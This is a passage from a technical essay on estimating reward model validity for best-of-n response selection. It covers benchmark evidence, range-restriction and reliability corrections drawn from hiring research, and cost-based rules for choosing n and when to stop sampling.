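| Pairwise accuracy | Implied ρ |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 65% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.81 |

An accuracy of 65% sounds barely better than guessing, but under these assumptions it means that best-of-n recovers 45% of the possible gain.

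In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived an equivalent relationship as an integral, which they solved numerically. They found that some reward models' best-of-n results were far from the predicted curve, and suggest that errors other than independent noise may be responsible.

Ties make the conversion from pairwise accuracy to correlation unreliable even when the pairs are random. In Landesberg's main study, GPT-5 ordered 67.6% of untied pairs correctly, which converts to a correlation of 0.53, about twice the measured 0.27. Counting each tie as half right lowers the accuracy to 55.2%, which converts to 0.16, well below the measured value. When a judge gives many ties, the correlation therefore has to be calculated directly from the scores.

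Benchmark pairs cause a different problem because benchmark designers often choose pairs with a clear winner, which can inflate the validity estimate. A reward model with a validity of 0.45 orders 65% of random pairs correctly. On pairs whose quality differs by two standard deviations, it orders 76% correctly, and the formula would give an estimated validity of 0.73. Two standard deviations is less than twice the average gap between random responses, so even moderate selection can make the estimate misleading.

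When answers are either right or wrong, benchmarks usually pair one right answer with one wrong answer, which leaves out pairs of equal quality. If half the answers are right and scores are normally distributed within each group, 65% accuracy on the remaining pairs corresponds to a correlation of only 0.26 between score and correctness.

Averaging accuracy over prompts can also inflate the estimated correlation. If accuracy is 50% on half the prompts and 100% on the rest, the average of 75% converts to a correlation of 0.71, although the average correlation is 0.5. The formula is best used only for a rough first estimate from a published accuracy figure, and only when the pairs were random responses to the same prompt.

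### How well benchmarks predict best-of-n results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factuality, maths and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one acceptable response above three worse ones, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests. Across the reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result.

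That is high enough to make the benchmark useful for drawing up a shortlist. But the 113 models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and a developer usually wants to choose between a few good ones. All the responses also came from one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The benchmark's predictions also depended on how well its subjects matched the task. Scores on its maths section were especially informative about maths and coding, but it predicted results on an instruction-following test and a trivia test less well.

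Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts recovery in a more artificial setting. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing different shares of the preference labels, and used each in turn as the gold reward model for the others. They measured recovery, which they call the normalised drop ratio. Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with recovery, but reward models with similar accuracy could have quite different recoveries. For maths prompts, the rank correlation with recovery was 0.61 for accuracy on maths, but only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects.

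A reward model should be tested on the generator's own responses because the size of the gain from best-of-n depends partly on how much those responses vary, which other models' responses can't show. In the same experiments, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on responses from the model they used for best-of-n predicted recovery no better than accuracy on responses from other models. That seems to count against testing on one's own generator, but they were asking which reward model performs best.

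*RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger best-of-n improvements in code and maths, again with a single generator. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, found that three benchmarks had rank correlations with best-of-n performance of only 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26. These values are consistent with a ranking of just six reward models. If so, none of the correlations is distinguishable from zero, and the results give little reason to trust the benchmarks for personalised use but are too imprecise to show that they fail.

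The PPE benchmark, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), is the closest to best-of-n in its design. It has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model. Frick and colleagues obtained the benchmark's headline correlation of 77% with human preferences by training nine language models with nine reward models and asking people to compare the results, so it does not measure how well PPE predicts reranking.

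Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used the PPE responses to study reranking. For 13 reward models and five tasks, they chose a limit on n using half the prompts and checked on the other half whether it improved results. It clearly did in nine of 130 tests, eight of them in coding. Low within-prompt accuracy identified these cases almost as well as a statistic based only on the highest-scoring responses (0.972 against 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So the usual accuracy metric can be quite informative about selection when it is measured on the relevant task and compares responses to the same prompt.

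A public benchmark can help a developer reject weak reward models with little effort, but it can't supply ρ for a particular generator and set of prompts. A reward model's accuracy can also vary drastically between tasks. On PPE, InternLM2-7B ordered 73% of maths pairs correctly but only 44% of coding pairs, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### A procedure for measuring validity

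1. *Choose the prompts.* Draw a random sample from the prompts that the system will actually receive, and analyse subjects such as coding and creative writing separately. Keep the prompts for which all the responses are about equally good. PPE discards prompts that a model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly, which makes sense for comparing reward models but would exaggerate the average gain in use.

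2. *Sample the responses.* Use the same language model, system prompt and temperature as in deployment, and leave out deliberately bad responses. Eight to 16 responses per prompt is a sensible number. Estimating each prompt's average uses up the equivalent of one response, which wastes half the labels with two responses per prompt but only an eighth with eight. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that adding responses usually improved prediction more than adding prompts, with shrinking returns. With P prompts and m responses each, the standard error of the correlation is about (1 − ρ²)/√(P(m − 1)) for normal data. Landesberg's interval was twice as wide as this formula implies, so with 200 prompts and eight responses each it is safer to expect an uncertainty of ±0.1 than ±0.05.

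3. *Collect the labels.* Use careful human ratings, or automatic tests where they capture what matters. Raters should see all the responses to a prompt together and use a scale fine enough to separate them. Have a second person rate some of the responses independently, because noise in the labels lowers the measured correlation. Another language model is a risky reference, especially if it belongs to the judge's own family. Statistics that need no labels are no substitute. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated a common measure of internal consistency for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. The result was 0.522, while error-free verdicts on the same answers gave 0.523.

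4. *Calculate the correlation and the gain.* Subtract each prompt's average from its scores and its quality ratings, then correlate the deviations over all prompts to get ρ. For the gain, also divide each prompt's score deviations by their standard deviation. The covariance between these standardised scores and quality, averaged over prompts, estimates the average of ρσ. Multiplying it by M_n gives the predicted gain in quality points. If a prompt's scores are all tied, enter zero for that prompt. With normal data this method underestimates the gain by about 8% with four responses per prompt and 2% with 16, because the standard deviation of a small sample tends to be too low.

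5. *Compare the prediction with actual selection.* The labelled responses can show what best-of-n would have gained at every n up to the number of responses K. Rank a prompt's responses from the lowest score to the highest. The response at rank j wins a random draw of n with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight responses, for example, best-of-4 returns the top-scoring one 50% of the time, the next 29% and the third 14%. Weight the quality ratings by these probabilities, after giving tied responses their average rating. Gui and colleagues warn against extending the resulting curve beyond K, since a problem confined to the very highest scores may not show up in a smaller pool. For best-of-64, a developer can score 64 responses to each of 100 prompts and have people rate only the winner and one random response, which takes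 200 ratings.

6. *Report enough for someone else to use the result.* Give ρ, the average spread of quality within prompts, recovery at the intended n, and the share of prompts with a tie for the top score, all broken down by subject. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole prompts, since responses to the same prompt are not independent. State the generator, its settings and the source of the labels. When the generator changes, collect new labels before reusing the figures. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge on one model's responses and found that the calibration carried over to three other configurations, but it overrated the deliberately unhelpful responses by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend 50 to 200 new labels for each configuration to check average ratings. A correlation within prompts needs more than that.

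## Correcting validity for range restriction and noisy labels

Developers often have labels for different responses from the ones they want to study. For example, they may have ratings only for responses that passed an earlier filter, or only for responses from last year's model. Employers face a more severe version of this problem, because they want to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants but can measure performance only among the people they hired. Hiring researchers have formulas for estimating the correlation between test scores and performance among applicants from the correlation among hires, but they still disagree about when to use them.

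### Why filtering lowers a correlation

People hired for their high test scores differ little in those scores, but they differ as much as all applicants do in everything the test misses. The test therefore accounts for a smaller share of the differences in their performance, an effect psychologists call *range restriction*. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) simulates 5,000 people whose test scores and performance correlate at 0.60. Among the half with the higher test scores, the correlation is only 0.40, although the test is no worse.

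The usual correction goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903, and psychologists now know it as Thorndike's Case II. Let r be the correlation in the filtered group, and let u be the standard deviation of scores in the full pool divided by their standard deviation in the filtered group. The correlation in the full pool is then

ρ = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

The formula follows from what filtering on the score leaves unchanged:

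1. Suppose quality rises along a straight line with slope b, with scatter e around the line. If the scores have standard deviation s, they explain b²s² of the variance in quality and leave e² unexplained. The ratio of the two, b²s²/e², equals r²/(1 − r²).
2. Filtering on the score changes s but leaves b and e alone. Going back to the full pool multiplies s by u, and so multiplies the ratio by u².
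3. Therefore ρ²/(1 − ρ²) = u²·r²/(1 − r²), and solving for ρ gives the formula.

A correlation of 0.30 in a group with half the full pool's score spread (u = 2) corrects to 0.53. The formula also works in the other direction, so a reward model with a validity of 0.60 in the full pool has one of 0.35 in a pool with half the score spread (u = 0.5).

| Measured correlation | u = 0.5 | u = 1.5 | u = 2 |
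| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Case II assumes that the filter acted on the score itself, that the line stays straight outside the filtered range, and that the scatter around it is the same at every score. Dunbar and Linn's simulated data met all three conditions, and the formula brought the 0.40 back up to 0.58.

For best-of-n, both standard deviations have to come from within prompts, like the correlation.

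Predicting the gain does not require the formula. The product ρσ in the gain estimate equals the slope b times the spread of scores in the full pool. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) notes that filtering on the score does not bias this slope. Suppose the filtered responses have a score spread of 1, a quality spread of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.30, which gives a slope of 0.45 points of quality per point of score. If the full pool has a score spread of 2, best-of-16 should gain 0.45 × 2 × 1.77, or about 1.6 points. Using only the filtered figures would predict 0.8. Correcting the correlation but keeping the filtered quality spread would predict 1.4, which is still too low because quality also varies more in the full pool. The slope method still assumes a straight-line relationship between score and average quality, but it does not require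 equal scatter around that line.

### Correcting to the right pool

The right value of ρ is the one for the pool that best-of-n will choose from, so the correction can raise or lower the estimate.

Suppose a developer samples 16 responses to each prompt and, to save money, sends raters only the eight that the reward model scores highest. The correlation among those eight understates the reward model's validity for choosing among all 16. The developer has already scored all 16, so u is easy to calculate. It would be about 1.7 for the top half of a large normal pool. But if the product will also discard the bottom eight by some other means before the reward model chooses, the uncorrected correlation is the relevant one.

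A validation set that mixes responses from strong and weak models usually has a wider score spread than any one model produces, so the correction lowers the validity estimate. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used responses from 20 models and from human writers, and deliberately prompted for some of the errors. Correcting for spread may not be enough, because a new generator can also change the slope. When Malik and colleagues used reward models for reinforcement learning, results could be much worse if the reward model and the model in training came from different lineages, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. This effect could not have been predicted from u, though reranking may be less sensitive to it than training.

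A model already trained against the reward model has learned to write responses that score well, so its scores may vary less than the original model's did. The smaller spread would lower the reward model's validity even if the reward model judged the new responses as well as the old ones, and it may well judge them worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model is at best the closest fit to human preferences on the responses it learned from. Unless it can represent those preferences exactly, a different set of parameters would fit the new responses better, and no number of labels on the old responses would be enough to find those parameters.

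A reward model can stay reliable while a language model is trained against it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward while training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, against it, and checked all 25,600 samples in each run against an answer key. The reward's predicted probabilities of correctness differed from the actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, and this gap did not widen during training. The gap for a standard judge was 14 points. Calibration is not the same as validity within prompts, but the reward would have become less calibrated if it had started to overrate wrong answers. The questions had known answers, and I would not expect the result to carry over automatically to essays. Quality itself was also restricted in these runs. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so even a perfect selector would have gained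 nothing in those groups.

### When a different filter chose the responses

Often the filter was something other than the score under study, such as an older reward model or a human editor. Restriction is then indirect, and its effect depends on how closely the filter's ranking agrees with the score under study. If the filter keeps the top half and correlates at 0.5 with that score, the score's u is only 1.09. At a correlation of 0.9, u is 1.44.

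Indirect restriction can reverse a comparison between two tests. Dunbar and Linn give an example of two tests with validities of 0.50 and 0.45 and a correlation of 0.50 with each other. If an employer hires the top 30% on the better test, the validities among those hired fall to 0.29 for the better test and 0.33 for the other. Similarly, a developer who compares the current reward model with a proposed replacement, using responses that the current one selected, could replace a better model with a worse one.

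If the filter's scores z are available, a three-variable formula, Thorndike's Case III, handles this. With x for the new score, y for quality, and u now the ratio of the spreads of z, it is

ρ_xy = [r_xy + r_xz·r_yz·(u² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_xz²(u² − 1)]·[1 + r_yz²(u² − 1)]}

In another of Dunbar and Linn's simulations, the true validity was 0.60, the filter correlated at 0.90 with the test, and the correlation among the selected half was 0.41. The three-variable formula gave 0.59. Case II, which treats the test as if it had been the filter, gave 0.54. Case II tends to correct too little in such cases, although here its estimate was still closer to the true validity than the uncorrected correlation was.

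Even the right formula gives errors when the line relating scores to outcomes bends or the scatter around it is uneven. Dunbar and Linn report simulations in which the filter kept the top tenth. The corrected validity was too low when the line flattened at extreme scores and too high when the scatter narrowed there, and the first error was about three times as large as the second. A reward model that stops tracking quality among the responses it scores highest would produce this flattening. If a developer also has an estimate from unfiltered responses and the corrected validity is clearly lower, the gap may reflect flattening that would limit the gains from large n.

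### Weighting the responses instead

Case II extends a line into a region with few or no labels. Inverse-probability weighting makes the weaker assumption that the selected cases include some of every kind, but in the wrong proportions. *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments* (Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues at Amazon) weights each employee by the overall hiring rate divided by that person's estimated chance of being hired. An employee who had only a small chance then stands in for the many similar applicants whom the company rejected. The paper then computes the correlation from the weighted means, variances and covariance.

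Bakhos and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants. In one population, the test had no predictive value among weak candidates, who made up most of the applicants but few of the hires. With 100,000 applicants, the raw correlation among hires was too high by 0.12 on average, and Case II increased the error to 0.14. Weighting, with a cap on extreme weights, came within 0.01 of the true value. In another population, where the raw correlation was 0.15 too low, Case II removed about half the error and weighting removed nearly all of it. These simulations favored weighting because it used the true hiring probabilities with some random noise added, whereas an employer would have to estimate them from résumés.

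A developer can choose in advance how likely each response is to be rated. For example, raters could see every response in the top half by reward and a random tenth of the rest, and each rated response from the bottom half would then count ten times. The random tenth is essential because weighting cannot recover responses that have no chance of being rated, as happens when the filter discards everything below a cut-off.

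Weights can also adjust for a change of generator. Each old response's weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that for a model trained to maximise reward with a KL penalty, the weights grow exponentially with the reward. Ackermann and colleagues retrain a reward model on existing comparisons as the language model changes, without new labels, weighting each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this gave better final models than standard training.

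The weights soon become extreme for long responses. If the new model assigns each word of a 500-word response just 1% more probability than the old one did, the response gets a weight of about 145, and a pair of such responses gets about 21,000. A few responses can then dominate the estimate. Ackermann and colleagues mention the common remedy of raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. The method seems worth trying after a modest change to the generator, but after a large one I would pay for new labels.

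### Noisy labels

Raters disagree, and random errors in their ratings lower the correlation with any reward model, however good. If R is the reliability of the ratings, meaning the correlation between two independent raters' ratings of the same responses, the validity against an ideal, error-free judgment is

ρ = r / √R

A measured correlation of 0.30 with a reliability of 0.60 becomes 0.39.

Ratings of employees are noisy. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of 0.46 for managers and 0.61 for other workers. They recommend measuring agreement between different raters, because one supervisor's ratings of several qualities tend to agree even when the supervisor is wrong about the employee.

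Studies of model responses often report the rate at which two raters prefer the same response of a pair. Under the normal model, the formula that converts a reward model's pairwise accuracy into a correlation also converts this agreement rate into a reliability. Raters who agree on 65% of random pairs have a reliability of 0.45, and raters who agree on 75% have a reliability of 0.71. Correcting a measured correlation of 0.30 for unreliability would give 0.45 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Averaging the ratings of k people raises the reliability from R to kR/(1 + (k − 1)R), so if one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.45, the average of two people's ratings has a reliability of 0.62.

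Raters are also more reliable on some qualities than others. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that LLM judges' ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings on dimensions where humans agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness (correlations above 0.4). The paper concludes that the same dimensions are hard for humans and models. That may be right, but noisy human labels would produce the same pattern even if the judges were equally good on every dimension.

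The reward model picks the same response whether its validity is reported as 0.30 or 0.39, so these corrections don't improve its choices. The same is true in hiring. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity of assessment centres, in which candidates work through simulated tasks, at 0.29. Assessment centres had not become any better at picking managers when they later raised the estimate to 0.33. They did so because assessment centres are mostly used for managerial jobs, where performance ratings are less reliable.

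Correcting for label noise also leaves the predicted gain in quality points unchanged. Noise lowers the correlation by a factor of √R and inflates the apparent spread of quality by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Multiplying a corrected correlation by the raw spread of the ratings overstates the gain, by 29% when R is 0.60. The correction is useful for estimating recovery and for comparing reward models validated by different raters. It assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the reward. If the raters and the reward model both overrate long answers, the raw correlation is already too high, and dividing by √R raises it further.

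The estimate of ρ should not be corrected for noise in the reward itself, because best-of-n selects responses using that noisy reward. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 LLM judges rate each response ten times, and even the best judges' repeated ratings disagreed about a quarter of the time. A developer who validates the average of ten ratings and then deploys a single rating will overestimate ρ.

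When both corrections apply, Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for reliability first, because the reliability estimate usually comes from the filtered group too. With r = 0.30, R = 0.60 and u = 2, this order gives a corrected validity of 0.64, and the reverse order gives 0.69.

### The dispute over hiring validities

For decades, hiring researchers routinely applied these corrections. A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which has more than 6,500 citations, reported only corrected values. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that many of those values were too high.

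| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes came from newer data, but the main argument was about u. Researchers can usually calculate u only in studies that tested applicants, and if the employer used the test to hire, u can be large. About 80% of validity studies test existing employees, whom the employer generally hired by other means. Sackett and colleagues argued that restriction in these "concurrent" studies is usually small, and that earlier reviews had corrected them with values of u taken from the applicant studies. Without a sound estimate of u, they prefer to leave the result uncorrected and say that it is probably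 too low.

Oh and colleagues object that this treats an unknown u as if it were 1. They put typical values at about 1.3 to 1.4 for cognitive tests and no more than about 1.1 for personality tests. Both sides quote the inverse, so 1.4 appears in their papers as roughly 0.7. Oh and colleagues prefer to estimate the applicants' spread from national norms, reduced by about 10% because applicants for one job vary less than applicants in general. In a longer critique, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue that strong restriction in concurrent studies is quite plausible. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argue that cognitive tests show similar raw validities in both kinds of study, which suggests similar restriction. They also defend Hunter's 1983 analysis of a US government aptitude test, the source of the high estimate for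 cognitive ability.

In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer that the similar validities come from combining applicant studies that used the test for hiring with those that didn't. A 1984 review that separated them found average raw validities of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in applicant studies that didn't use the test to hire, and 0.26 in those that did. Their argument predicts this pattern, though the studies also differed in other ways. They also say they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, and repeat this in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023).

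The argument over Hunter's analysis shows how uncertain u can be even with a lot of data. Hunter's figure corresponds to u = 1.5. A 2019 reanalysis of technical reports on the same test gives 1.3, which Sackett and colleagues reduce to 1.16 with the 10% adjustment. A newer set of studies of the test, covering about 38,000 people, gives 1.06. For a validity of 0.31, these four values give Case II estimates of 0.44, 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33.

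Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, warn that if a ranking corrects some predictors and not others, a difference between two predictors may reflect only the corrections. They recommend treating all predictors alike and testing how much the results depend on the assumptions. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections are unrelated to their rule against correcting without a sound estimate of u. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, considers it dubious to use corrected validities for selection at all.

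Newer data have not settled the matter. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis of 153 samples from this century, found a raw validity of 0.16 for cognitive ability, or 0.22 after correction. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), which Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran helped write, replies to critics of such tests.

I think Sackett and colleagues are right that nobody should borrow u from a different kind of study. I also think their critics are right that leaving u out amounts to assuming u = 1. Bobko and colleagues' advice to vary the assumptions is consistent with both points.

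### Using a range when u is unknown

If a reward model has a measured validity of 0.30 and u could lie anywhere between 1 and 2, the estimate of its corrected validity ranges from 0.30 to 0.53. Best-of-16 would then improve quality by 0.53 to 0.94 standard deviations. If even the lower gain justifies drawing 16 samples, the decision does not depend on u. The share of responses that an old filter kept determines u only if the filter ranked them by the same reward and nothing else.

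Correction also increases sampling error. In Dunbar and Linn's example, with 100 people in the selected group and u = 2, the corrected correlation is 0.50 and its standard error is 0.135, compared with 0.092 for the uncorrected correlation. Regaining the lost precision would take about 117 more people.

Developers can usually narrow the range more easily than employers can, because measuring u requires fresh responses and their scores but no human ratings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) already recommends tracking score distributions after deployment to detect drift. Developers can calculate the spread from the same records, provided that these include the responses best-of-n rejected.

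## Setting n by the cost of samples

While the validity is positive, the simple theory recommends another response every time, so it gives no stopping point until someone puts a price on samples. Employers face the same question about how much testing is worth paying for. Their standard tool is the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser model. Brogden supplied its estimate of the gain in 1949, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser added the cost of testing in 1965, as Cabrera and Raju recount in *Utility Analysis* (2001). With a term for how long employees stay, it reads

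gain over random hiring = N_s · T · r · SD_y · Z − N · C

| Term | Hiring | Best-of-n sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N_s | Number of people hired | One response per prompt |
| T | Average years in the job | Number of times someone uses the response, usually 1 |
| r | Validity of the test | ρ |
| SD_y | Dollar value of one standard deviation of yearly performance | V·σ, where V is the value of one point of quality |
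| Z | Average test score of those hired, in standard deviations | M_n |
| N · C | Number of applicants times the cost of testing one | n · c, where c is the cost of generating and scoring one response |

Sturman and Judge (1995), in *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes*, give realistic inputs from a company that hires 20 secretaries a year. Each job attracts about 30 applicants, secretaries stay for six years, and one standard deviation of performance is worth about $6,000 a year. Sturman and Judge put the average score of those hired at 2.23, so a test with a validity of 0.31 would be worth 20 × 6 × 0.31 × $6,000 × 2.23, or about $498,000. At the prices they list, giving one of the tests they consider to all 600 applicants would cost about $1,500.

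If testing were the only cost, the company should test well over 1,000 applicants for each job. It can't, because it would have to find them first. *A Model for Personnel Recruiting and Selection*, an early operations-research paper, therefore chooses the number of recruits and the passing score together to minimise total cost. A developer doesn't have this recruiting problem, because the thousandth response costs about as much as the first.

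### The best n

For one prompt, the model becomes

net value = V·ρ·σ·M_n − c·n

The nth response is worth drawing if it adds more value than it costs, that is, if Vρσ(M_n − M_(n−1)) is greater than c. For large n, M_n rises at about the same rate as √(2 log n), whose slope is 1/(n√(2 log n)). Setting the value of that slope equal to the cost gives

n·√(2 log n) = Vρσ/c

The right-hand side is the most samples a developer would buy to raise the winner's score by one standard deviation. If that number is 100, the equation gives n = 37. The exact values of M_n give 40, because M_n rises slightly faster than the square root.

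| Vρσ/c | Best n | Best n if validity halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 40 | 22 |
| 1,000 | about 320 | about 170 |

The square root changes so slowly that the best n is nearly proportional to Vρσ/c. Where cost is the only limit, a developer with a reward model half as valid should draw only a little more than half as many responses, because each extra response adds less value. When Vρσ/c is below about 1.8, even a second response costs more than it is worth.

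Moderate mistakes about the ratio do little harm. If the ratio is really 100, a developer who thinks it is 50 draws 22 responses and loses 4% of the attainable net value, and one who thinks it is 200 draws about 74 and loses 6%. Large mistakes lose more, especially overestimates. Overestimating the ratio by a factor of 7.5 leads to about 245 responses and loses 80% of the net value, while underestimating it by the same factor leads to seven responses and loses 27%. It is therefore safer to guess low when V is very uncertain.

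### Why employers struggled to price performance

An employer can count applicants and look up the price of a test, but accounting records rarely show how much more a better secretary is worth. The model needs this information to estimate SD_y, the standard deviation of job performance in money. Cabrera and Raju say the difficulty of estimating SD_y kept the model out of practical use for more than 25 years.

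In 1979, Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and two colleagues proposed estimating SD_y, the standard deviation of employees' yearly dollar value, by asking supervisors. Each supervisor estimated the yearly dollar value of employees at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles. On a normal curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles are each about one standard deviation from the middle, so SD_y can be estimated by averaging the difference between the 85th and 50th percentile values and the difference between the 50th and 15th. For computer programmers, the researchers suggested that supervisors consider what an outside firm would charge for the same work.

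Supervisors often gave very different values for the same percentile, and some would not or could not distinguish a 50th-percentile employee from an 85th-percentile one. Hunter and Schmidt later suggested a shortcut, using 40% of average salary as a low estimate and 70% as a high one. Cabrera and Raju report that the percentile method tends to give much higher figures than the 40% rule. When they wrote, it was still unclear how accurate either method was.

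The estimates could add up to enormous totals. Hunter calculated that ability testing by the US Employment Service could raise productivity by about $80 billion a year. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter from National Academies Press in which an expert committee reviews the claim, replaces his inputs one at a time:

| Input | Hunter | Committee's higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity, or improvement in validity | 0.5 | 0.2 |
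| SD_y, as a share of wages | 40% | 20% |
| Average score of those hired | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Years of benefit | 3.6 | 3, after discounting |

No input changed by more than a factor of 2.5, but together the changes cut the estimate to about $10.75 billion. The committee thought $1.5 billion to $10 billion was plausible. The lower figure accounts for the fact that most applicants whom the service rejects find work elsewhere. The committee was reluctant to publish even that range, because stating the gains in dollars "lends a false precision to the analysis". For best-of-n, overestimating the inputs by this much would lead to the 245 responses in the example above.

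Managers were wary of such figures too. Latham and Whyte (1994), in *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, gave 143 experienced managers a proposal for a valid selection procedure. Showing them an analysis that estimated substantial net benefits made them less likely to support the procedure. The effect may be fragile, since Carson, Henderson and Becker (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, failed to reproduce it. Still, Cabrera and Raju found no study in which managers showed strong support for utility analysis.

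In *Utility analysis: do estimates and format matter?*, 185 managers were indifferent to the size of the dollar estimate, which counts against the obvious explanation that the figures looked too good to be true. Steven Cronshaw, who had presented the analysis to managers in a follow-up to Latham and Whyte's study, thought that it may have come across as a hard sell. Murphy (2012), in *How the unintended consequences of organizational interventions complicate the assessment*, blames the lack of credibility on what the estimates leave out. They usually include only productivity and omit other effects, such as the risk of a discrimination lawsuit. They also multiply one year's benefit by the average tenure, as if the benefit never faded.

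Another reason for doubt is that the standard calculation compares a test with random hiring, and almost no employer hires at random. Sturman and Judge reanalysed earlier studies of tests that employers might add to an interview. They found that the calculation overstated the test's added value by 84% on average, although they had to assume how strongly tests and interviews correlate. Random selection is the right comparison for a developer who would otherwise show users a single random response. If the product already reranks responses with a cheaper reward model, the value of replacing that model depends on the improvement in ρ.

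### What a better response is worth

For model responses, the counterpart of SD_y is Vσ, the value of one standard deviation of quality among responses to the same prompt. A developer can adapt the percentile method by comparing a median response with one better than about 84% of the others and estimating what the difference is worth to the person who will use it. The estimate is easiest to make when someone has to fix the response. If the better draft saves an editor 20 minutes at $30 an hour, Vσ is $10. With a validity of 0.3, an extra standard deviation of score is then worth $3.

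*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kind of tasks that researchers pay online participants to do. The average cost per task was $0.03 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and less than $0.25 for the two most accurate models. If generating and scoring one draft costs $0.03, the editor's ratio is 100 and the best n is 40. At $0.25, the ratio is 12 and the best n is 7. The more expensive model may still be the better choice, because its average draft may be better.

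In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) assign dollar costs to mistakes, extra waiting time and declining to answer. On difficult maths problems, they found that reasoning models offered the better trade-off once a mistake cost more than $0.01. They expect the cost of errors to far exceed the cost of running the model in most serious work. If they are right, Vρσ/c will often be in the thousands. Cost would then place little practical limit on n, because the budget would allow far more responses than most developers have tested their reward models on.

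Casual conversation has no such price. An operator can guess at V from subscriptions or from how often users ask for another answer, but these guesses could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

### Stopping early on some prompts

A fixed n wastes samples when an early response is already excellent. It also draws as many samples for a prompt whose responses are nearly identical as for one whose responses vary widely, although the best n is nearly proportional to σ.

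Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat sampling as an instance of the Pandora's Box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A player pays to open boxes with random prizes and may keep the best prize found. With identical boxes, the optimal rule is to stop once the best prize v reaches a threshold τ, which satisfies

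average of max(v − τ, 0) over a new draw = c

The threshold τ is the score at which the average gain from one more draw equals its cost. If Vρσ/c is 100 and scores are normal, τ is 1.94 standard deviations above the prompt's mean. Reaching it takes 38 responses on average, though about one prompt in 14 takes more than 100. The chosen response scores an average of 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, and a fixed n would have to be 60 to match that. In this ideal case, stopping at the first response that reaches τ therefore saves 37% of the samples.

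Nobody knows a prompt's score distribution in advance, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it as responses arrive by fitting a curve to the scores above the median. They err toward a high threshold while the estimate is uncertain. They also convert each score into an "acceptance rate" that compares it with an estimate of the prompt's 99th percentile. When all responses score about the same, even an ordinary one is close to that percentile, so sampling stops early.

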